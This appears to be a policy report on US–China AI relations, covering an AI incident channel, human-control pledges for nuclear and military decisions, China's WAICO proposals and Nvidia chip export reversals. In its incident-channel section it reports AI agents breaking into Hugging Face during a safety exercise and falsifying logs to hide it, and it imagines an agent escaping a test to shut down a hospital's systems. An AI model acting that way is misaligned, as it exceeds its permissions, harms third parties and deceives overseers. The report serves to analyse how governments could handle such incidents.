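Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its rule on renting advanced chips. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and of an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared before Washington had published its own account. Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted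 AI regulations. On the same trip, however, he had told the wider meeting that he opposed "globalist" ones.

It is doubtful whether the promised AI session took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have repeated that date. On 24 November, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a note saying the session was still due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session by 4 December.

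They did announce other meetings that month. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and on 13 November China's Defence Ministry described the meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and the Commerce Ministry confirmed it on the 19th. The board's agriculture group held its first talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* reported.

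The silence about AI therefore makes a separate session less likely, but it doesn't rule one out, since China took ten days to describe the military meeting and only a week had passed since 27 November. The governments could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, because the September texts are loose enough to allow it. But the summit lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it can't have settled how a technical warning system would work.

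There is also no public sign that the incident channel operates. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 4 December the Chinese Foreign Ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

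### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent escapes the test and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials see what looks like an attack from the United States. For the channel to help, the company must notice what its agent has done and tell the US government, which must decide the incident is serious enough to report, then reach someone in Beijing who understands the message and has reason to believe it.

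A company can take too long to notice that its AI agents have attacked someone. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government could have spent a week honestly denying any knowledge of the attack.

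Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents. Both countries have parts of such a system, though neither country's rules were designed to warn a foreign government. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

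The two governments also need a threshold for reporting. If it is too low, officials will miss important alerts among routine ones, and if it is too high, they will spend the first hours of a crisis arguing about whether to call. Triolo would have them report any AI agent that got into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan, the Brookings fellow, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. His threshold would be easier to agree on, but Triolo's would give earlier warning and more practice. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says anything involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

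Technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' AI safety institutes, would have to answer the line, and they would need permission to speak. The line would be no use if either government refused to answer for fear of looking weak. After the balloon incident of February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem, because a country that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

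The rule given earlier for updating odds shows what a message would have to contain to persuade Chinese officials. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the hospital attack was an accident. If Washington would phone to say so in 90% of accidents, but also in 60% of deliberate attacks, the call should raise their estimate only to 60%. If Washington also hands over the agent's records and helps to shut the agent down, which it would do in half of all accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, the estimate should rise to about 91%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the call persuades mainly because of the records and help that come with it.

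Those records might show how an American company builds its agents and how those agents break into computers, which Trump says he doesn't want to share. The records might also be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a government could pass on a false record without knowing it. The two sides would do well to agree in advance to share a small set of information that is hard to fake and safe to reveal, such as the addresses an agent used and when its operator shut it down.

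A warning sent before the victim notices anything would be even more convincing, because an attacker would rarely send one. But this would require companies to find their own accidents quickly.

### What brought the two governments back

The attack on Hugging Face came two months before the New York talks, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The September agreement was about this kind of event. In June, Bessent had stressed the danger of falling behind China, but in September he spent much of his time on the channel. The incidents probably explain why the governments agreed on this measure. They are not the whole explanation, because Xi had proposed working together on AI nine months before the Hugging Face attack.

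The trade truce gave both governments a reason to keep meeting and a team to do it. Without the consultations led by Bessent and He, officials would have had to create a new forum, as Biden's did, and protect it from every dispute over chips. China also had a reason to keep Trump friendly. According to the Straits Times article on the chip row, Beijing believes that divisions within his administration are behind the latest chip restrictions, and hopes he will restrain them. An AI dialogue that requires little of China would fit that aim.

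The leaders' rapport seems to matter mostly because it leads to summits, where officials need something to announce. Chan told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead also gives him more freedom to approve AI talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could make Washington less willing to talk.

The truce probably did most to make the talks possible, while the incidents gave the two governments something to discuss. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, which could test this explanation. If it lapses and the AI talks continue, fear of accidents is sustaining them. If the talks stop too, they were probably a by-product of the trade deal. An extension would not settle the question.

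This history also suggests that chip controls were less decisive in 2024, because Xi asked for closer coordination on AI despite the November 2026 rule, which Bessent's department helped write. If the November session never met, though, the rule may have been one of the reasons.

### How to tell when talk becomes negotiation

At Busan, the two governments traded a pause in American export controls for a pause in Chinese ones. The AI dialogue has not yet included an exchange like this, in which each side gives up something it values on condition that the other does too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship can bear. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

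The earliest sign of change would be a written definition of an incident, with a deadline for reporting one. A report that embarrassed the government that sent it would be better evidence, especially if the other side would not have found out otherwise, because governments rarely volunteer bad news unless they expect the same in return.

It would mean even more if the two sides promised to notify each other of very large training runs, or to withhold any model that failed a test they had both accepted. Beijing might ask for looser chip controls in exchange. That wouldn't be a bad sign for a treaty, because it would mean Beijing saw the promise as a significant concession.

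Progress could be slow even if both governments want it. The American and Chinese militaries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but took until 2014 to adopt rules for encounters between their ships. China broke off the talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. If talks on a superintelligence treaty also took 16 years to produce their first rules, those rules would come after even the latest date in ControlAI's estimate.

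## Pledges of human control over nuclear and other military decisions

The United States and China have agreed on one limit to the use of AI, that humans must keep control over nuclear decisions. Biden and Xi announced it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a broader understanding about human control of military decisions. Neither pledge comes with inspections. The pledges may show that the two countries can limit AI together, or only that each will promise to do what it already intended.

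### The wording agreed in Lima

The two governments published separate accounts of the Lima meeting, with almost the same wording for the pledge. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says they "stressed" the same need. Xinhua's Chinese text uses a word meaning "should". None of the three versions contains "shall" or "will", which governments normally use to bind themselves. The sentence doesn't mention AI, though in both governments' accounts it comes in a passage about AI.

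In the American account, the leaders also agreed on the need to address AI's risks, improve its safety and develop military AI prudently. The rest of the Chinese passage mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Beijing was apparently willing to go on record about nuclear weapons but not about military AI in general.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made such a statement and had not agreed on one at Woodside a year earlier. The agreement followed "months of reported resistance", according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). In the White House transcript of Sullivan's briefing, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter said China had recently refused to sign a document from a summit in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. The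 reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, but Sullivan wouldn't speak for Beijing.

Beijing's reluctance may have had little to do with AI. China has long avoided discussing its nuclear arsenal with Washington because the American arsenal is much larger. Agreeing to any joint statement about nuclear weapons was therefore a small concession, even if China did not want AI to launch them.

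### What a human decision can hide

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons comes after several other steps. Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles, and analysts judge whether they are real. Officers then brief the leader and present a list of possible targets. If the leader orders a launch, crews carry it out. The Lima wording covers only the leader's decision. A government could let AI interpret the radar signals, pick the targets and draft the advice without breaking the pledge. The pledge also leaves out conventional forces, although a war between the two countries would probably start with them.

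American policy was already stricter than the Lima pledge, so the pledge required nothing new of the United States. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima pledge did not mention informing or executing the decision.

In a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, both countries' forces are on alert. A Chinese AI system that combines satellite and radar data reports a 97% chance that American missiles are heading for China's silos. The report is wrong because the system has misread a fault in one satellite. Real missiles would arrive within half an hour, and contacting the leadership takes part of that time, so the officers on duty have only a few minutes. They can't check the data from dozens of sensors that quickly, and none of them wants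 to dismiss a real attack, so they recommend firing before the silos are destroyed. China's leader asks how sure they are, is told 97%, and gives the order. A human has decided to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima pledge requires, but no human has verified that an attack was happening.

In September 1983, satellites falsely reported five American missiles, and a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether the warning was real. He reasoned that a surprise attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. If an AI had already combined all the evidence into a single figure, he would have had less to reason with.

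Even a more accurate machine can make this problem worse. If a warning system gives f false alarms a year and officers catch a share c of them, the number of mistaken warnings that reach the leader each year is

f × (1 − c)

In an invented example, an old early-warning system gives one false alarm every ten years and officers catch 95% of them, so a mistaken warning reaches the leader about once in 200 years. A new AI system gives a false alarm only once in 40 years, but the officers trust it more and catch only half, so a mistaken warning reaches the leader about once in 80 years. If the officers had stayed as sceptical as before, the figure would have been once in 800 years. This is why a ban on AI in early warning would not clearly be better than the Lima pledge. The risk depends on whether people still check the machine, which is hard to write into an agreement.

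Conventional forces face the same problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions must stay with people.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's term for AI. In the same interview, he also put it more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

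Both of Bessent's versions cover conventional war, which the Lima statement did not. But the Lima statement called for human control, while Bessent spoke only of human involvement. An officer who gives a fleet of drones its orders and then lets them choose their own targets is involved in the attack but doesn't control what they hit. Bessent's two versions also differ in scope, since destroying a single truck takes a military decision but is hardly a major operation. The narrower version, which covers only major operations, would leave both countries free to use the automatic guns that already defend their warships against missiles.

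VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In the part of the Chinese account that Global Times published, Xi called for human control of AI in general, without mentioning armed forces. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More than a week later, TechRadar noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

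The main evidence for the military understanding is therefore Bessent's own account. He called it one of the main achievements of a trip that had few others, so he had a reason to make it sound firmer than it was. He probably didn't invent it, since Beijing could easily have contradicted him. But the two governments might disagree about what they agreed to, and without a text nobody could settle the dispute.

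Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of the declaration does not mention AI. Its four points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the American, Russian and Chinese versions differ mainly in the order of the names. No government therefore seems to have removed a passage on AI from its own version.

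The fourth point could easily have included a sentence like the one from Lima. Its absence is only weak evidence that Trump or Xi had lost interest, because Putin would also have had to accept the sentence. He told reporters that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

### Summits and votes

Governments also discuss military AI at a series of summits that began in The Hague in February 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's non-binding "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both countries declined to endorse the declaration.

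In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. It demanded that people keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, in the wording reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). This goes well beyond the Lima pledge, because those systems carry the warnings before a leader's decision and the orders after it. The United States voted against the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Every other nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

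The Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI more generally, by 167 votes to five. It called for little more than informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. China is not on the United Nations list of opponents or abstainers, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. The American delegation objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A year earlier, under Biden, the United States had voted for a similar resolution.

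| Occasion | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Principles for military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN vote, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications | Against | Against or abstained |
| UN vote, December 2025 | Talks on military AI | Against | In favour or did not vote |
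| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Principles for military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent |

The UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution began by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Nuclear-armed states usually resist such language regardless of what else a resolution contains, so the vote doesn't prove that either country wants machines in its command system. But neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other the same rule on human control without the disarmament language.

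The American position also changed with the president. Biden's government endorsed the Seoul document and voted for talks on military AI, but Trump's government later refused to take similar steps. When reporters asked in Lima whether Trump would honour the nuclear pledge, Sullivan said he had no assurances. A treaty meant to last 20 years would have to survive several such changes of government.

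### A first limit or an easy promise

Sullivan described the pledge as a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety, saying "you need to start somewhere". Treaty advocates need this argument, and it has a precedent. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won. Two years later they signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles and let each country's inspectors into the other's bases. The two leaders were prepared to go further than their early statement, though the statement did not cause the treaty.

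Other statements did not lead to further progress. In 1998 President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other's countries, a promise that nobody could verify and either side could reverse in minutes. No agreement to limit the two arsenals followed. The five main nuclear powers repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev formula in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. China was already building up its arsenal, which the Pentagon expects to reach 1,000 warheads by 2030.

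Sceptics can also cite Sullivan, who said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. Few leaders would want to give up the power to start or prevent a nuclear war, especially to a machine that might make a mistake. If so, each side would keep the Lima pledge even if the other broke it.

This is also why the pledge can work without inspectors. Checking compliance would be extremely difficult, since inspectors would have to examine some of each country's most secret computers, and engineers could change the software after they left. But a country gains little by cheating when the main effect is a greater risk of starting a war by accident. Cheating on a halt to superintelligence might bring a far larger gain. The Lima pledge does limit both governments, but it is poor evidence that they would accept a limit they were tempted to break.

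A government could still be tempted to break the Lima pledge if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this case, a system that would have let officers in a deep bunker launch the remaining missiles. If American AI became much better at finding Chinese missiles and command posts, Beijing might want a system that could retaliate even if nobody survived to order it. Deciding against one because of the pledge would be real restraint, though outsiders might never learn of it.

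A written version of the Shenzhen understanding, with the same terms in both languages, would be easier evidence to look for. It would confirm that Beijing accepts what Bessent described, but neither side would have to give up much. They would concede more by agreeing to a rule about warning. For example, the two governments could promise that no alarm will reach a leader until officers have confirmed it from two kinds of sensor without AI's help. Armed forces that want to save every minute would dislike this, so agreeing to it would suggest that both governments will give up some military advantage to make AI safer. The sceptics' view would gain support if both governments praised human control but rejected any rule that required their forces to change what they do.

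## China's proposals for global AI governance

Beijing has made its fullest proposals on AI at international conferences, outside its talks with Washington. In July 2025 it published a thirteen-point plan for governing AI, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an organisation for AI cooperation. China has proposed hardly any bans on what people can build, which a treaty on superintelligence would need. Supporters of such a treaty can still cite the plan and the agreement as signs that China wants international rules.

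### The initiatives of 2023 and 2024

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip export rules. The timing may be a coincidence, since his speech was already scheduled. In the initiative, he called on developers to make sure AI always stays under human control, and supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern it. He also objected to countries using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology, which plainly referred to the United States.

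In 2024 China concentrated on "capacity building", or helping poorer countries acquire and use AI. That July the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, with American support. China had supported an American resolution on safe AI in March. Under Biden, the two governments could evidently support each other's resolutions when these were non-binding.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

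Premier Li Qiang announced the next proposal on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) noted that the White House had published its own AI plan a few days earlier.

Only the tenth of the thirteen points is mainly about safety. In it, Beijing calls for prompt risk assessments, stricter rules for riskier systems, a system for testing AI, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. The proposed information sharing resembles the incident channel the two governments agreed on 14 months later. The plan lists "controllability" among its general aims but never mentions superintelligence or AI that escapes its operators. It also doesn't specify who would test which models or what would happen to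 a model that failed.

Beijing supports the existing international standards bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, and wants industry to help them write technical standards faster. Such standards are usually voluntary for countries and companies.

The plan's section on computing infrastructure conflicts with a treaty that would count the chips in data centres and cap what they could train. Beijing wants the world to build power supplies, networks and data centres faster, especially in developing countries. It also proposes a "unified computing power standard system" to make data centres easier to build and connect. This could also help negotiators of a cap, who would need an agreed way to measure computing power.

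Beijing's support for open source is harder to reconcile with controls on dangerous models. It wants developers in different countries to share software and documentation freely, and Chinese companies already publish many of their best models. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with enough chips can train it further. The plan does call for safety guidelines for open-source communities, and it limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. It doesn't define "non-sensitive", but Beijing could use the term to justify withholding a dangerous model.

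For developing countries, Beijing proposes joint laboratories, training, shared data and help with infrastructure. It also proposes that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. For treaty advocates, this may be the most useful idea in the plan, because governments would first have to agree on what a good assessment is.

Beijing calls the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance. It supported two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law.

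### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a new international body, which became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials described it as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. Trump, who had met Xi in Busan two days earlier, had already flown home. Xi told the other leaders that WAICO could set rules and make AI a public good, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

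Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi opened that year's Shanghai conference. No country had formally announced before then that it would join. Eight more signed at the end of the month, and by 12 August China's foreign minister put the total at 38. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 or European Union country. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's people. But their populations add up to about 40% of the world's, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

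WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. It accepts the principles of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Its stated purposes are to spread the benefits of AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with risks together. It also aims to align its members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Any state may apply.

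According to Magliveras's article-by-article account, each member of the organization would have one vote on a Council, which a Secretariat would serve. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and the Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 votes could carry a decision if all 26 voted, so China could lose a vote.

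China would have other ways to influence the result. Anna Sytnik, a Russian member of an expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, wrote in Kommersant that the agreement sets no limit on the share of the budget that one donor may provide. It also creates no permanent body of independent experts, so members with few specialists of their own may have to rely on drafts from Chinese officials and companies.

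The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China's legislature approved it in November 2026, making China the first founder to do so. The Russian site Klerk.ru reported that the Russian government's acceptance took effect on 26 November, but it is unclear whether the agreement itself was in force by then. Members had already held a summit in Beijing, which Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* called the organisation's first.

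Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Asia-Pacific countries to "deepen cooperation" on AI, as Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

### What a treaty would need and China has not proposed

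The table compares China's proposals with the main parts of a superintelligence treaty such as MIRI's draft. The last column is based on Magliveras's and Sytnik's accounts of the agreement.

| A treaty would need | Action Plan (2025) | WAICO agreement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on AI capability or on computing power | Absent; calls for more computing power | Absent |
| A count of chips and data centres | Absent | Absent |
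| Inspection by foreigners | Absent; suggests recognising other countries' safety assessments | Absent |
| Penalties for violations | Absent | Absent; members settle disputes by consultation |
| Limits on dangerous research | Absent; encourages open sharing | Absent; encourages joint research |
| Rules for military AI | Absent | Excluded, since the organisation covers only civilian uses |
| China and the United States as parties | Binds nobody | China has ratified; the United States has not signed |

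WAICO covers only civilian AI, so even if it later adopted strict rules, any member could continue the forbidden work in a military laboratory. A treaty on superintelligence would have to cover anyone able to build it, including armed forces, which would be an obvious place to hide a project.

WAICO's Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could in principle create an inspectorate. But WAICO's members haven't promised to admit inspectors, and the inspectors would have no access to the United States, where most of the leading developers are. By comparison, *Article III* of MIRI's draft, in the version published by If Anyone Builds It, would have a 15-member council approve challenge inspections, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

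Magliveras is more hopeful. He thinks WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them if it ever drafted its own rules. Such principles would be significant if they stopped a Chinese company from doing something it wanted to do. WAICO could also help enforce a treaty once Washington and Beijing had made one, since its members include many countries where a developer might otherwise hide a cluster of chips.

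### The American response

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI whoever proposes it. Its own Action Plan includes a policy of countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control or govern AI centrally.

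US opposition is a bigger problem for a treaty than for WAICO, which can operate without the United States and has little power. MIRI's draft treaty would have an international council authorise large training runs, which is about as centralised as AI governance could be. An American government that won't discuss ethical guidelines in Shanghai would have to reverse its position to accept that.

Washington is offering packages of American AI to the countries China is courting, as its Action Plan proposed. On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote these packages, with government loans and guarantees to help buyers. China's offer is more modest. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Xi calls for equitable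 global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). But China's open-weight models are free to download, which makes them attractive to governments that can't afford an American package.

Some countries want to belong to both the American and Chinese groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in June 2026 and China's WAICO a month later. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in a rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If Washington acts on this warning, countries will be choosing between suppliers, and their choices will be weak evidence of what they think about AI's dangers.

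### Three explanations of Beijing's motive

One explanation is that China's leaders are worried about AI and want other countries to help manage it. Xi has called for AI to be "safe and controllable" since at least 2023. In his July 2026 speech he said it needed laws, technical warnings and emergency response systems, as Cumhuriyet's *Çin'den 'güvenli ve kontrol edilebilir' yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) reported. Beijing's domestic AI rules are better evidence of how worried it is than its international proposals, which place almost no burden on Chinese companies. An ethics plan released on the day of Xi's speech, for example, asks each country to control risks "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). That wording lets each government decide how strict to be.

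A second explanation is that China wants to lead the developing countries, which have most of the votes at the UN. This explains far more of what Beijing has done, including its emphasis on training and infrastructure and its founding of an organisation in which few other members could build a frontier model. A government mainly concerned about superintelligence would have begun with the countries that might build it. China also received the sort of recognition a would-be leader wants when UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, in remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

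China hasn't fully won this leadership. Only seven of the 11 BRICS members signed the WAICO agreement, by Sytnik's count. India, which also wants to speak for developing countries, stayed out. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September 2026, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai conference but didn't mention WAICO.

The third explanation is that Beijing wants to weaken American export controls. In the 2025 plan, it asked countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and in 2026 Xi urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents WAICO as one of two paths for the world, the other centred on American export controls. At the first summit, Iran likewise called for affordable access to chips and models and criticised "unilateral coercive measures".

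But WAICO can't change American law, and Beijing has had better results from direct bargaining, such as the deal at Busan in which each side paused export controls. WAICO could make American export controls more embarrassing for Washington and find customers for Chinese technology, though China has too few advanced chips to supply many to its partners. Weakening the controls is therefore probably a welcome side effect of WAICO rather than its main purpose.

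A desire to lead developing countries fits China's record best, and it is compatible with real concern about risk. It suggests that Beijing would want any treaty to give those countries a prominent role. MIRI's plan for a council that starts with only the United States and China might embarrass Beijing, because the Chinese government says that no handful of countries should govern AI.

### What an offer of arms control would contain

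A Chinese proposal meant as arms control would be addressed to Washington and would set a numerical limit, such as the largest training run either country may allow. It would cover both military and civilian projects, and specify how each side could check on the other and the consequences of cheating. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, most likely an easing of the US chip controls.

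China has proposed treaties on other technologies. In 2008, it and Russia presented a draft treaty banning weapons in space. The draft included definitions and prohibitions but left verification to a possible later protocol, which the United States objected to, among other things. China has published no comparable proposal on advanced AI.

A Chinese proposal to halt superintelligence would by itself be weak evidence of sincerity, because the United States is ahead and would give up more. The Soviet Union made a similarly one-sided offer in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons. It proposed to ban them and destroy existing ones within three months, but did not include international inspectors. An offer to open even one Chinese data centre to foreign inspectors would be more convincing.

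The lack of such an offer is weak evidence that China doesn't want a treaty. If a Chinese government willing to accept inspected limits had a 30% chance of proposing them publicly by now, and an unwilling one had no chance, then someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that Beijing was willing should lower it to about 41%. The 30% is a guess, and it may be too high, since Washington has said it would reject any such scheme and few governments like to make public offers they expect to be refused. Beijing could also make the offer privately in the AI dialogue, and outsiders might not hear of it unless Washington accepted or someone leaked it.

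## American reversals on selling Nvidia chips to China

An entente of democracies would have to keep the best AI chips from China for years. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to license the H200, which calculates almost seven times as fast as the H20. Few H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026, mainly because Beijing kept them out.

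### What the two chips can do

The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules, of 2,368. The H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840

The H200's calculating speed is more than three times the level at which the 2023 rules require a full licence. Training speed depends heavily on calculating speed, so a developer would need six or seven H20s to match one H200 in training.

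TPP understates how well the H20 runs a finished model. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again, which limits its speed:

tokens a second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

The table applies this to one person using a model of 70 billion numbers, each stored in one byte. Nvidia based the H200 on the older H100.

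| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Most tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | 69 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but answers a single user about 20% faster. This advantage shrinks when one chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the model's weights once and use them to generate everyone's next token. By the same arithmetic, computing speed becomes the limit at about 37 users for the H20 and about 200 for the H200. Long conversations favor the H20 because the chip must also reread each user's earlier text.

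### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip complied with the earlier rules (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs*, 2025). The requirement would apply indefinitely. The chip's fast connections had raised concern that China could use it in supercomputers (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The restriction also covered the MI308, made by Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, but recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

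About three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could sell the unmodified H20 again, as Becher described in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In April China had started to require export licences for rare-earth magnets, and some Western car factories had run short within weeks. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal that restarted magnet shipments.

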